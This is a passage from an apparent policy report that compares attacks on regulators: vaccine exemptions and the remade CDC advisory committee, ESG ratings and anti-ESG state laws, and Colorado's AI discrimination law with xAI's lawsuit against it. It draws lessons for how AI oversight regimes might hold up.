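|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 91.7% | 94.5% | 5.5% |
| 15 | 93.3% | 96.2% | 3.8% |
| 18 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 2.6% |

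Health agencies round this to a target of 95%, and the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2025) wants every community to reach it. Coverage among American kindergartners fell from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.4% in 2025–26. If none of the remaining children were protected, about 89.6% of kindergartners would be immune, and each case would infect between 1.2 and 1.9 others on average.

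That estimate overstates the risk in one respect, because some children without vaccination records have had the vaccine. But it also assumes that children mix evenly, which understates the risk because families who refuse vaccination tend to live near each other and share schools and churches. In a town with 70% coverage, one case would infect about four to six others. Jen Kates of KFF, a health policy research group, told the Arizona Daily Star that large drops in certain areas were driving the national decline. In Minnesota, one county accounts for most of the state's measles cases.

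The share of kindergartners with a religious or personal exemption rose from 1.9% in 2020–21 to 4.0% in 2025–26, according to Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *New CDC data shows increase in vaccine exemptions and less vaccine coverage* (2026). Those exemptions alone are most or all of what a measles vaccine mandate can allow and still work. Counting medical exemptions, the rate was 4.2%, and it was above 5% in 24 states, according to the CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (2024), which the agency updated in August 2026.

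The same CDC figures show that exemptions are only part of the problem. About 280,000 kindergartners had no record of completing the MMR series, but only about 155,000 had an exemption from any vaccine. At least 125,000 were in school with neither a complete MMR record nor an exemption. Some had probably fallen behind on their shots or lost their paperwork, and their schools had let them in anyway. A state could fix much of this by enforcing its existing rule, without overriding anyone's conscientious objections.

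### What happened when states closed the exemptions

All American states require vaccines for school, and most excuse families with religious objections. Omer and colleagues (2006) found that whooping cough was about 50% more common in states that granted exemptions easily than in states that made them hard to get.

California first made personal-belief exemptions harder to get, then abolished them. From 2014 parents who wanted one had to show that a health professional had discussed the risks with them, and the share of kindergartners with one fell from about 3.1% to 2.5% in a year. After a measles outbreak that began at Disneyland, the legislature ended these exemptions, including religious ones, from the 2016–17 school year. The share of kindergartners with all their required vaccines rose from 90.4% in 2014–15 to 95.6% in 2016–17.

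The ban was only partly responsible for the rise in vaccination. Pingali and colleagues (2019) studied the counselling rule, the ban, and a campaign to stop schools from admitting children provisionally without following up. The three measures overlapped, so their separate effects are hard to measure, but the campaign probably contributed a good deal.

Some objectors also avoided the requirement through medical exemptions. The share of kindergartners with one rose from about 0.2% before the ban to 0.9% in 2018–19, an increase equal to more than a quarter of the old personal-belief rate. Delamater and colleagues (2017) found that medical exemptions rose most in counties where personal-belief exemptions had been most common, so many of these children probably came from the kind of family that had used personal-belief exemptions. A few doctors wrote large numbers of medical exemptions. In 2019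 the legislature gave state officials power to review doctors who wrote five or more a year, and the rate fell. Families could still avoid the requirement by teaching their children at home.

The Californian evidence is fairly encouraging for regulators, because closing the exemption raised coverage even though some families switched to other exemptions. But the change also moved the dispute, first into doctors' offices and then into court. The Supreme Court had upheld compulsory vaccination in 1905, and for decades judges rejected most religious challenges. After New York abolished its religious exemption in 2019, Amish schools that refused to comply sued over their fines. They lost on appeal, but in December 2025 the Supreme Court told the appeals court to reconsider, citing its own ruling earlier that year that parents with religious objections could withdraw their children from lessons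 using storybooks with gay and transgender characters.

Plaintiffs in such cases often argue that a state which excuses children for medical reasons must also excuse them for religious ones. States reply that medical exemptions serve the rule's purpose of protecting children's health, while religious exemptions work against it. If courts accept the plaintiffs' argument, no state will be able to offer medical exemptions alone. Since August 2026 the federal government has backed the objectors. President Trump ordered the attorney general to support "meritorious" lawsuits against state laws that conflict with religious freedom or parental authority, according to the White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026).

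### HPV, hepatitis B and the timing of politics

Dan Kahan, whose experiment showed how the perceived values of experts affect opinions of the HPV vaccine, argued in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (2013) that the political fight over it was avoidable. Merck, the manufacturer, sought fast-track approval for girls and women only. It won approval in June 2006 and campaigned for states to make the vaccine compulsory for schoolgirls. Within months, legislators in about half the states were arguing over bills. Most parents first heard of the vaccine through that argument, often in partisan news, rather than from a doctor.

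The vaccine against hepatitis B, which is also sexually transmitted, had been introduced with little controversy. The CDC's advisers recommended it for all infants in 1991, and health officials in most states used routine procedures to add it to the list of vaccines required for school. Kahan thought Merck's HPV vaccine could have had a similar reception if the company had waited for ordinary approval covering both sexes and left mandates to health officials.

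The comparison is suggestive, but the two vaccines differ in other ways. Doctors give one to newborns and the other, the HPV vaccine, to children near puberty, when the link to sex is much harder to ignore. The HPV vaccine was also more expensive and arrived when parents could organise online.

The hepatitis B vaccine drew little controversy at first, but in December 2025 Kennedy's new advisers voted to stop recommending it for every newborn and to leave the choice to parents and doctors when the mother had not tested positive. Supporters reasonably pointed out that several European countries vaccinate only the newborns of infected mothers. The case for the universal dose is that some infected mothers never get tested, and an infant who catches the virus usually carries it for life. Choosing between the two policies means weighing many unnecessary injections against a few serious infections.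 Trump's order of August 2026 adopted the narrower policy on hepatitis B but kept the HPV vaccine, which had been more controversial at first, on the list for all children.

### New advisers and a new schedule

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) had advised the CDC on vaccines for about 60 years. On 9 June 2025 Kennedy removed all 17 of its members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026). Kennedy described the committee as riddled with conflicts of interest and promised that new members would restore public trust. According to AJMC (2026), researchers had found that reported conflicts among the government's vaccine advisers had fallen steadily for 25 years and were at historic lows in 2024.

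Kennedy named the first replacements two days later, although appointments had usually taken about two years. At least six of the new members appeared to have no vaccine expertise and three had only a loose connection to the subject, according to Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee* (2026). This was political capture, meaning that one political side took control of an oversight body and used it for its own ends without abolishing it. The evidence on conflicts of interest does not support the claim, which Kennedy's supporters would make, that the drug industry had captured the committee first.

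The largest change came on 5 January 2026, when the CDC stopped recommending six vaccines for all children and advised them only for high-risk groups or after a discussion between parents and a doctor. Officials had compared the United States with 20 similar countries and found that it recommended unusually many vaccines. They did not consult even the remade committee or explain why not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026).

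The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, suspended the new schedule, the appointments of 13 advisers and every vote since their arrival. The government had argued that the schedule was only a recommendation, but Murphy said it had legal effects because federal and state laws refer to it, including one that determines from the schedule which vaccines the government buys for poorer children. He also found that the CDC's director had no authority to rewrite the schedule without the committee.

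The committee had been easy to capture because Congress never created it. The surgeon general set it up in 1964 under a general power to appoint advisers, and its independence depended largely on custom. But over the years, legislators had written the committee into laws on other subjects. Those references protected the schedule by giving the judge grounds to hold that the CDC could not ignore the committee.

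The ruling disrupted the work of the committee, which had not met since March and had cancelled two meetings by October (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). One of the suspended votes had recommended a new treatment that protects infants against a common lung virus, and it is now unclear whether insurers must cover it. Two Justice Department lawyers complained in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026) that a single judge had frozen the national immunisation system. Some of the appeal judges also doubted whether Murphy had justified blocking the appointees. The government did not appeal against the suspension of the schedule or the votes.

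Instead, Trump issued his own list in an order of 10 August 2026. The order recommends vaccines against 11 diseases for all children and advises states to reconsider their school requirements. It also recommends splitting the MMR vaccine into three injections once separate products are available in the United States, and giving childhood vaccines at separate visits, which would create more chances to miss one. It attributes the delay in earlier changes to litigation. States decide which vaccines schools require, so the order's effect will depend mostly on them (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2026).

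### Rival schedules and trust by party

By then, the distrust was coming from the other side. The American College of Physicians, a doctors' association, called the remade committee "politicized" and accused it of bias, according to IFLScience's *RFK Jr's child vaccine policy changes and anti-vaccine advisory panel blocked*. Conservative critics had made almost the same complaint about the CDC during the COVID-19 pandemic.

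Doctors and state officials responded by creating rival sources of advice for people who no longer trust the official one. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own 2026 vaccine schedule, which still covers 18 diseases, according to YubaNet. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed the West Coast Health Alliance in September 2025 to issue joint advice, and mostly Democratic-led states in the Northeast set up a similar group. California also changed its law so that insurers must follow medical societies' advice even where the CDC's differs.

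A rival schedule can keep doctors' practice steady, but it lacks the legal weight of the official list, which many laws on insurance and federal purchasing refer to. Kennedy has also claimed that doctors who depart from CDC recommendations lose their protection from lawsuits over vaccine injuries, although the Congressional Research Service notes that the health department has not changed the rules to do this. In September 2025 the main association of health insurers promised that its members would keep covering the vaccines on the earlier list, but only until the end of 2026.

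In KFF's polls, the share of adults who trusted the CDC at least a fair amount for reliable information about vaccines fell from 63% in September 2023 to 47% in early 2026, after control of the agency had changed. Among Democrats it fell from nearly nine in ten to a little over half. Among Republicans it stayed at around four in ten, even though their party had taken power. KFF asked the same question before and after the change of government, which Pew has not done in its surveys on AI regulation.

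Kennedy had promised to restore trust, but so far the agency has lost trust on one side without gaining it on the other. Some Republicans value vaccines and may have disliked the changes, while others may distrust federal health agencies no matter who runs them. The polls do not distinguish between these explanations, but either would be a problem for a politician who hopes to make an overseer acceptable by replacing its staff.

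### Measles in 2025 and 2026

The United States had 285 confirmed measles cases in 2024 and 2,289 in 2025. The total for 2026 had reached 6,943 by 3 December, according to *Measles Update* (Parkinson, 2026). About two-thirds of those cases came after early August. On 17 November, PAHO withdrew the measles elimination status the country had held since 2000. The virus had spread mostly among unvaccinated people, according to *U.S. and Mexico officially lose measles-elimination status* (PBS News, 2026).

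Not all of this can be blamed on the new leadership. Kindergarten coverage had already fallen from 95.2% to 92.5% by 2024–25, and most of those children had reached the usual age for a first dose years before Kennedy took office. The measles vaccine also stayed on every version of the federal list. The threshold calculation predicts large outbreaks after several years of growing exemptions and lax enforcement. Any separate effect of the changes at the agencies will show up mainly in children who start school later.

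The CDC's tone has changed. In August 2026 the CDC (2026) announced that coverage "remained high", reported a 0.1% decline and encouraged parents to discuss "vaccination options" with their doctors. The figure was about right for one year of MMR coverage, but the agency left out the long fall below 95%. A year earlier, the health department had told Axios that vaccination was a personal decision (*Vaccine rates for kindergartners fall as exemptions rise*, 2025). The CDC still collects and publishes the figures, so anyone can check its statement against its own data.

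Federal and state counts of measles deaths have been harder to reconcile. In late November the CDC reported nine deaths while state figures suggested at least 14, according to The Straits Times' *US CDC reports nine measles-related deaths in 2026* (2026). By 4 December the figures were 12 and at least 15. The gap may be innocent, since officials are still working out a standard definition of a measles death, but people who already suspect the CDC of playing down the outbreak are unlikely to wait for that explanation.

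### Where AI differs

Vaccine rules reach millions of families and concern their own children's bodies, while the heaviest duties in New York's and California's AI laws fall on a handful of large companies. Officials can check all of those companies, and hardly any citizen has to do anything to comply. A congregation that distrusts New York's AI office can vote against the politicians who support it, but it cannot weaken the office by refusing to comply, the way Leicester's parents weakened the vaccine rules.

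Exemptions are also riskier when there are so few firms. A measles vaccine mandate can still work with about one refusal in 30, while one exempt AI developer could account for most of the danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of five developers has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year if it follows the rules and a 2% chance if it does not. The total risk is about 0.5% if all five comply and about 2.4%, nearly five times as high, if one gets an exemption.

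Exemptions from AI rules probably do much less harm when the rules concern values rather than catastrophe. If a religious school chooses a tutoring program that fails the state's content standard on marriage, the effects fall mainly on its own pupils, whereas an unvaccinated child can infect others. Parents and the school may still overlook those pupils' interests, which is also a common objection to vaccine exemptions.

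A captured AI overseer would be harder to replace than a captured vaccine committee. Paediatricians could publish their own schedule within weeks of the CDC's because the trials behind most vaccines are in medical journals. Much of the evidence about unreleased AI models is held by the companies that built them, so a rival tester would need the companies' permission, or a law granting access, to see it.

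## ESG investing: private ratings, state retaliation and the retreat of firms

Vaccine agencies act with the force of law, so some of the distrust they face is distrust of government itself. Investing is a good test of whether private standards, which people are free to ignore, avoid this problem. Investors who use environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria judge a company by things like its carbon emissions, its treatment of workers and the independence of its board, as well as by its profits. Many rely on ratings from specialist agencies. The agencies' early customers included religious organisations, and the US Catholic bishops still publish their own investing guidelines.

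By 2020 more than 3,000 investors, with over $100 trillion between them, had signed a commitment to consider ESG information, though American law did not require them to. Republican-led states still saw ESG as a way of imposing left-wing values without a vote, and set out to punish firms for using it. Many of the largest firms have since backed down.

### How a rating is built

An agency decides which topics matter, finds a way to measure each one, and combines the scores using weights that add up to 1:

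rating = (w₁ × s₁) + (w₂ × s₂) + … + (wₙ × sₙ)

Here s₁ is the company's score on the first topic, w₁ is that topic's weight, and n is the number of topics. In an invented example, three agencies rate the same company out of 10.

| Agency | Emissions | Labour practices | Lobbying | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 (weight 50%) | 8 (50%) | not covered | 7.0 |
| B | 6 (40%) | 3 (40%) | 2 (20%) | 4.0 |
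| C | 6 (70%) | 8 (30%) | not covered | 6.6 |

Agency A judges a company's labour practices by staff turnover, which is low. Agency B counts lawsuits by employees, and there have been several. If A switched to B's measure, its rating would fall from 7.0 to 4.5. If it then added lobbying at B's weight, the rating would fall to 4.0. Agency C uses A's scores with different weights, and its rating differs from A's by only 0.4.

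Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, measured these sources of disagreement using six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies for 2014 and the 709 indicators behind them. They sorted the indicators into 64 topics and estimated each agency's weights. The average correlation between pairs of agencies was 0.54, with a range from 0.38 to 0.71. A correlation of 1 would mean that two agencies' ratings rose and fell in perfect step. For credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to default, the correlation between agencies is 0.99. A company in one agency's top tenth for ESG could be below average according to another.

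Differences in how the agencies measured the same topic caused 56% of the disagreement, differences in the topics they covered caused 38%, and differences in weights caused only 6%. Making every agency publish and harmonise its weights would therefore do little to reduce the disagreement.

### Do the ratings hide value choices?

Critics say that a single score hides political choices, and the study by Berg and colleagues partly supports them. It describes ESG performance as a concept based on "values that are diverse and evolving". Deciding whether lobbying should count against a company is a choice about what matters, although an agency may also skip a topic because it has no data. Disagreement over measurement is harder to classify. Judging an employer by staff turnover rather than lawsuits partly reflects a view of what good treatment is. But the agencies sometimes disagreed even on matters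 of public record, such as whether the chief executive also chairs the board, which differences in values can hardly explain. Agencies also tended to give a company similar scores across unrelated topics, as if their general opinion of it influenced each score.

The study measures disagreement among ratings, so it can't settle the main conservative complaint, that the agencies share a slant. If they all counted oil or coal production against a company, their ratings would agree more.

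The US Labor Department cited the MIT research when it proposed curbing ESG in retirement plans, according to Chief Investment Officer's *The Hodgepodge of ESG Investment Standards Sparks Controversy*. The researchers took a different view. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found that the ratings still contain useful information, especially about stock returns, and opposed standardising them because that would lock in an imperfect measure. AI auditors' tests for political bias already conflict, and opponents will probably use those disagreements in the same way.

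### Voting with other people's shares

Ratings alone do not force anyone to act. Conservatives worried more about the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which hold shares for millions of savers and usually vote on their behalf. At seven of nine large American coal companies, the three together own roughly 24% to 34% of the shares, according to the legal news service MLex. In 2021 the hedge fund Engine No. 1 replaced three directors of ExxonMobil with the support of Climate Action 100+, an investor coalition that BlackRock had joined the year before.

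The critics' best argument rests on fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to manage other people's money in their interest. Someone who buys an ordinary index fund has not asked the manager to fight climate change, and may work in a coal mine. If the manager uses that investor's shares to press for lower emissions, it is using the investor's property for a cause the investor may reject, and no election can remove the manager. People who don't object to climate policy can also worry about this power. John Coates, a Harvard law professor, warned in *The Problem of Twelve* (2023) that a handful of fund managers could come to control most large American companies.

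A court has accepted part of the fiduciary argument. In January 2025 a federal judge in Texas ruled that American Airlines had breached its duty of loyalty to employees by letting BlackRock's ESG goals influence their retirement plan. The judge later awarded no damages because the employees had not shown they lost money.

Defenders reply that climate change threatens the value of investments, so careful fiduciaries must consider it. In Global Finance's *Anti-ESG Investing Comes With A Cost*, Witold Henisz of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School asked how climate risk could not be a business issue. *How Attacks on Responsible Investing Could Hurt Climate Progress*, from the advocacy group Green America, cites a New York University review of more than 1,000 studies that linked sustainability to better financial performance. That link may arise partly because profitable companies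 can more easily afford sustainability programmes. The fiduciary argument also applies to the states, since a pension fund that avoids certain managers for political reasons may earn less for its members.

An asset manager with clients on both sides of the ESG dispute has no neutral option. Some pension funds in Climate Action 100+ pushed managers to take tougher positions, according to *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign* (Almazora, 2026). Texas threatened to stop doing business with firms that took them. One answer is to let savers decide how a manager votes their shares, though many will probably never use the option.

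### State boycott laws and what they cost

The dispute affected state officials more directly when S&P Global applied ESG indicators to their states' credit. Riley Moore, then West Virginia's treasurer, said that states would have to "bend the knee to the woke capitalists or suffer financial harm" (Insurance Journal, 2022).

Texas passed SB 13 in 2021. The law requires the state comptroller to list financial firms that "boycott energy companies", and bars state bodies from investing in or contracting with them. A firm boycotts if, without an ordinary business purpose, it refuses to deal with fossil fuel companies or takes any action intended to penalise them. A companion law bars contracts with firms that discriminate against the gun industry. Legislators in 17 states had proposed or passed restrictions on firms with ESG policies, according to Brookings' *Gas, guns, and governments*.

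In 2024 Texas's school endowment withdrew about $8.5 billion from BlackRock, less than 0.1% of the roughly $10 trillion the firm managed. The lost business alone can hardly explain why BlackRock changed course. It probably cared more about other states following Texas and about its legal risks. Texas took BlackRock off its blacklist in 2025, only after the firm withdrew from two climate organisations, according to the student law journal article *From Boardrooms to Courtrooms*. In May 2026 BlackRock's chief executive joined Governor Greg Abbott to announce a $30 million gift to train electricians and other tradespeople (Bernd, 2026, *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid*). The firm is now investing in Texas data centres and the gas plants that supply them.

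The laws also cost Texans money. Cities and school districts borrow by issuing bonds, which banks called underwriters buy and resell to investors. After the two laws took effect in September 2021, JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Fidelity left the market. Daniel Garrett of the Wharton School told Knowledge at Wharton that they had underwritten about 35% of the debt.

Garrett and Ivan Ivanov, a Federal Reserve economist, estimated the cost in *Gas, Guns, and Governments* (2023). They compared Texas borrowers that had depended on the five banks with those that had not. Both groups faced the same national interest rates and state economy, so if costs rose more for the dependent borrowers after the laws took effect, the banks' departure was the likely cause. They found that these borrowers did face higher costs, and attributed this to weaker competition among the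 remaining banks.

Garrett and Ivanov estimated that Texas borrowers would pay an extra $303 million to $532 million in interest on the $31.8 billion they raised in the first eight months, or about 1% to 1.7% of the amount borrowed. The estimate covers both the gun law and SB 13, the fossil fuel law, so it does not isolate the cost of protecting fossil fuels. It also covers only the first months, before other banks had much time to replace the ones that left. But the state's own taxpayers bore the cost, and Garrett doubted that the policy had slowed the flow of capital out of oil and gas.

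Some conservatives and libertarians oppose these laws. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites pension funds' own estimates that such laws would cost them $6.7 billion in Indiana, $6 billion in Texas and $3.6 billion in Kansas over ten years. The actual losses were probably much smaller, because pension managers had an interest in keeping their freedom to invest and Indiana's legislators softened their bill after seeing the estimate.

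### Courts on boycotts and free speech

A business group sued Texas in 2024, and in February 2026 the federal judge Alan Albright struck down SB 13. Albright found that the ban on "any action" intended to penalise energy companies covered protected speech, including arguing against fossil fuels (Duckworth, Huber and Pierce, 2026, *Texas Judge Strikes Down Anti-ESG “Boycott” Law*). He also found the definition of a boycott too vague for a firm to know what would break the rule. The comptroller had listed firms that said they had ordinary business reasons, without explaining why those reasons were unreliable. President Trump's order against "woke AI" is vague in a similar way.

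On 29 May 2026 an appeals court let Texas enforce SB 13 again while it considers the case. James Ho, a Republican appointee on the panel, wrote separately that the law "is about spending, not speech", according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar*. He thought governments may refuse to deal with firms that boycott others. Two Democratic appointees joined the one-sentence order but not Ho's opinion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Can Bar Agency Investment in Fossil Fuel Boycotting Firms* (2026). Texas has resumed enforcement (Pierog, 2026, *Texas resumes enforcing fossil fuel 'boycotter' law after appeals court action*). The appeal was still undecided in early November.

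Free speech claims can hurt either side of the ESG dispute. Companies have also used the First Amendment against California's climate disclosure laws, and AI developers could try the same argument against laws that require them to publish safety plans.

### The coal lawsuit

The states posed a more serious threat to the firms when they turned to antitrust law. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states, later joined by two more, sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. They alleged that the three had used their combined shareholdings to make coal companies produce less, and that this had raised prices. As evidence they cited the firms' membership of climate groups, public statements, and votes against coal company directors.

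In August 2025 the federal judge Jeremy Kernodle let most of the case go ahead. Kernodle thought the managers' decisions to join a climate group at around the same time could suggest an illegal agreement, as could their "shared moral imperative to combat climate change", according to Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*. The judge also found it plausible that BlackRock had misled investors in its non-ESG funds about how it used their shares. But Kernodle called the evidence of an agreement a close call and said the states might fail to prove it, according to ESG Today. BlackRock denounced the "absurd theory" that coal companies had conspired with their shareholders, ThinkAdvisor (2025) reported.

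The reasoning matters well beyond coal. If firms adopt a common standard because they share a moral aim, a court could treat that aim as evidence of collusion. AI developers that jointly promise to withhold a dangerous capability clearly face this risk.

Vanguard settled in February 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay $29.5 million, leave the Principles for Responsible Investment (a UN-backed investor network) and, for five years, vote its American funds' American shares only to further investors' financial interests. It also promised not to urge any company to take particular steps to cut carbon emissions, and to offer more investors a say in how it votes their shares. The voting promises fit the critics' fiduciary argument well, but the emissions promise goes further, since it appears to bind Vanguard even when a cut would make a company more profitable. BlackRock and State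 Street are still fighting the case. All three firms have retreated from ESG in the United States because Republican leaders have targeted them so often, according to Insurance Journal's *Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million* (2026).

### Federal pressure and the lost disclosure rule

Federal officials then targeted the rules on shareholder voting. In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, warned managers that they could lose the right to file a short disclosure form if they pressed companies on ESG issues. The form is for investors who own more than 5% of a company and don't seek to influence control, and the alternative is far more onerous. BlackRock and Vanguard temporarily held fewer meetings with companies. In October 2026 the SEC ended a year-long investigation of the Exxon vote without charging the three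 managers, but warned that joining a group that promotes rival directors could count against an investor. The commission had only two members at the time, both Republicans.

Proxy advisers, which recommend how investors should vote, became another target. Two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, dominate the business. In 2025 Texas passed a law requiring them to announce when their advice rested on ESG or other non-financial goals. Before the law took effect, Albright blocked the state from enforcing it against the two firms. On 11 December 2025, the same day as the order against state AI laws, Trump told federal agencies to review the rules on proxy advisers and look for antitrust violations. Glass Lewis had already said that by 2027 it would stop giving all its clients a single set of house recommendations and instead help them apply their own views.

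Public regulation has fared no better than private ratings. In March 2024, under President Biden, the SEC adopted a rule requiring listed companies to report material climate risks, and larger ones to report some of their emissions. Republican-led states and business groups sued, and the commission paused the rule within weeks. After control of the commission changed, it voted in March 2025 to stop defending the rule in court. The judges declined to decide the case without that defense and told the SEC either to defend the rule or to reconsider it properly. Companies have never had to comply with it. A government rule would have answered the complaint that nobody voted for ESG standards, but it was just as vulnerable to a change of government.

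### How the net-zero alliances emptied

Starting in 2020, banks, insurers and asset managers formed alliances whose members promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050. Each alliance published common guidance and checked its members' targets, which made it a weak kind of overseer, but any member could resign.

Vanguard left the asset managers' alliance in December 2022. The insurers' alliance lost many of its largest members in 2023, after Republican attorneys general questioned whether it broke antitrust law, and closed the following year. The six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance between early December 2024 and early January 2025, just before Trump returned to office. Texas's attorney general had been reviewing whether the banking alliance's members were breaking the state's boycott law. BlackRock left the asset managers' alliance in January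 2025. Days later that alliance suspended its work, which it has since resumed with looser commitments. The banking alliance closed in October 2025.

Regulated firms can end a regime by leaving it, without anyone repealing it, and a small increase in pressure may be enough. Suppose ten banks belong to an alliance, and membership is worth more when more banks belong, because it looks more normal and the criticism is spread more widely. Membership is worth 10 units to each bank when there are ten members, 9 when there are nine, and so on. Its cost rises in steps of 1, from 0.5 units for the least exposed bank to 9.5 for the most exposed, so all ten stay. Political pressure then adds 1 unit to every bank's cost. Membership now costs the most exposed bank 10.5 but is worth only 10, so it leaves. That reduces the value to 9 for the others, and the next bank, whose cost is 9.5, leaves too. This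 continues until no members remain, although the added pressure alone would have driven out only the first bank.

Real events followed a roughly similar course. The banking alliance weakened its climate target in April 2025, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer. Barclays said that after most global banks had left, the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work. Many banks kept their own targets, which they can now change without answering to the alliance.

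AI developers can't opt out of the New York and California laws, so those regimes are safer from this kind of collapse than voluntary testing agreements and industry pledges. The first large developer to drop an agreement or pledge would make it easier for its rivals to follow, especially if customers had not noticed the commitment.

### Cost and competitiveness in Europe

The retreat also had causes outside American politics. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised energy prices, which made oil and gas more profitable and avoiding them more expensive for investors. Companies also found that collecting ESG data took a lot of staff time.

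These pressures are easier to see in the European Union, where hostility to "woke capital" has been much weaker. The EU had planned to require about 50,000 companies to report on environmental and social matters, and the largest to check their suppliers for abuses. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, called the reporting rules a significant burden in a report on Europe's competitiveness. In December 2025 EU lawmakers agreed to limit reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover, which exempted the great majority. The supplier checks now apply only to companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in turnover, and the supplier law no longer requires companies to adopt climate transition plans.

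Foreign pressure also played a part. In an August 2025 trade statement with the United States, the EU promised to keep both laws from unduly restricting transatlantic trade. But the leaders of France and Germany had already called for scrapping the supplier law, mainly because of its cost to business. European companies could lobby for weaker rules but could not leave as the banks had left their alliance, and the largest companies will still have to comply.

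## Two US regimes under political attack: Colorado's AI discrimination law and the federal testing centre

European companies won weaker ESG rules mostly by complaining about cost. In American disputes over AI, opponents usually object on grounds of both cost and values, so it is hard to tell which objection defeated a rule. In Colorado, for example, the legislature replaced the state's AI discrimination law in May 2026, before it had taken effect, after two years of business lobbying and a few weeks of federal attack. The federal government's own AI testing centre has met much less opposition to its purpose, but it has stopped publishing its results, has no permanent head and now works more closely under the White House.

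### How AI became a party issue

Early state AI laws often had bipartisan support. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) tried to explain why, and why that support has since weakened. They used a survey of state legislators and a close study of laws that three states passed between 2019 and 2022.

A survey emailed to 7,355 legislators in December 2021 was completed by 129 people from 44 states. Of these, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Asked to choose, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern rather than something that would not be too difficult to address. They disagreed more about how to regulate. Formal government regulation appealed to 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans, and Republicans were 31 points less willing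 to build up the government's expertise in AI. The parties also split when AI touched on an existing dispute between them. For example, 51% of Democrats thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans.

Only about 2% of the legislators replied, and roughly 43 of the respondents were Democrats, so the survey can detect large gaps between the parties but not small ones. Legislators who answer a survey on AI may also be more interested in regulating it than their colleagues are.

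The researchers then read the hearings, speeches and votes behind the state laws. They identified four triggers that can turn a bill into a party fight: how its supporters define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who argues for and against it, and which existing policy area it falls into.

Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial risk software shows how much the definition of a problem matters to a bill's success. The software predicts how risky it would be to release a defendant before trial, and the bill at first required proof that such tools were free of bias. One legislator denied that the bias existed, and a representative of defence lawyers called the bill a solution in search of a problem. Its Republican sponsor then shifted to a different complaint, that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. The legislature dropped the bias requirement, kept public access to the tools'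 documents and data, and passed the bill unanimously. Commercial interest also helped, as the American Bail Coalition, whose members sell bail insurance and lose business when courts release people without it, was closely involved in drafting the bill.

In Illinois, the policy tool changed. A 2019 law, supported by both parties, required employers to tell applicants when AI would review their interview videos and to get their consent. Two years later, an amendment required employers that relied only on AI to choose whom to interview to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. The amendment had no penalties, and a Republican defended it in committee as "dipping our toe in the water", but a small group of Republicans voted against it.

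Colorado legislators split along party lines in 2021 over a law on discrimination in insurers' use of AI. Ten insurance associations opposed it, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. A year later a stricter bill, which paused purchases of facial recognition systems by police and schools, won some Republican votes. Six academics supported it and only two witnesses opposed it. Because the bill covered schools as well as police, legislators did not treat it as only a crime issue.

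Jacobson and colleagues call this kind of choice "subsystem shopping". A policy subsystem is an established area, such as insurance or criminal justice, with its own lobbyists, experts and party positions. AI touches many of these areas, so people who want a rule can often place it in one where the parties aren't already fighting.

The four triggers are hard to separate because they overlap. Colorado's two bills differed in topic, witnesses and policy tool at once. The study also left out bills that failed, where party conflict may have been worst. Jacobson and colleagues warn that agreement on mild rules may be a "pseudo-consensus", with Democrats hoping the rules will lead to more regulation and Republicans hoping they will prevent it.

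### What Colorado required in 2024

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, addressed a problem that divides the parties through the kind of formal duties that Republicans in the survey liked least. It covered "high-risk" AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, a school place or medical care. Developers and the companies using their systems had to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The companies using the systems also had to run risk management programmes and impact assessments, and the law required reports to the state attorney general. Violations could cost up to $20,000 each, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026).

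Under the law, an employer whose hiring software recommended 30 of every 100 men and 20 of every 100 women would have had to look for such a gap, work out whether it came from unlawful discrimination, and respond. The law did not require the two figures to be equal.

The law also excluded discrimination intended to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" from its definition of algorithmic discrimination. Opponents later used this exemption to argue against the law.

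Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the law despite stating reservations publicly, and invited legislators to revise it. They failed to agree on amendments in 2025. At a special session that August, they moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 and changed nothing else.

### The lawsuit and the equal protection argument

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court. It claimed that the law violated the First Amendment by forcing the company to change its chatbot, Grok, to fit the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also argued that the law was too vague, regulated business outside Colorado and denied people equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026).

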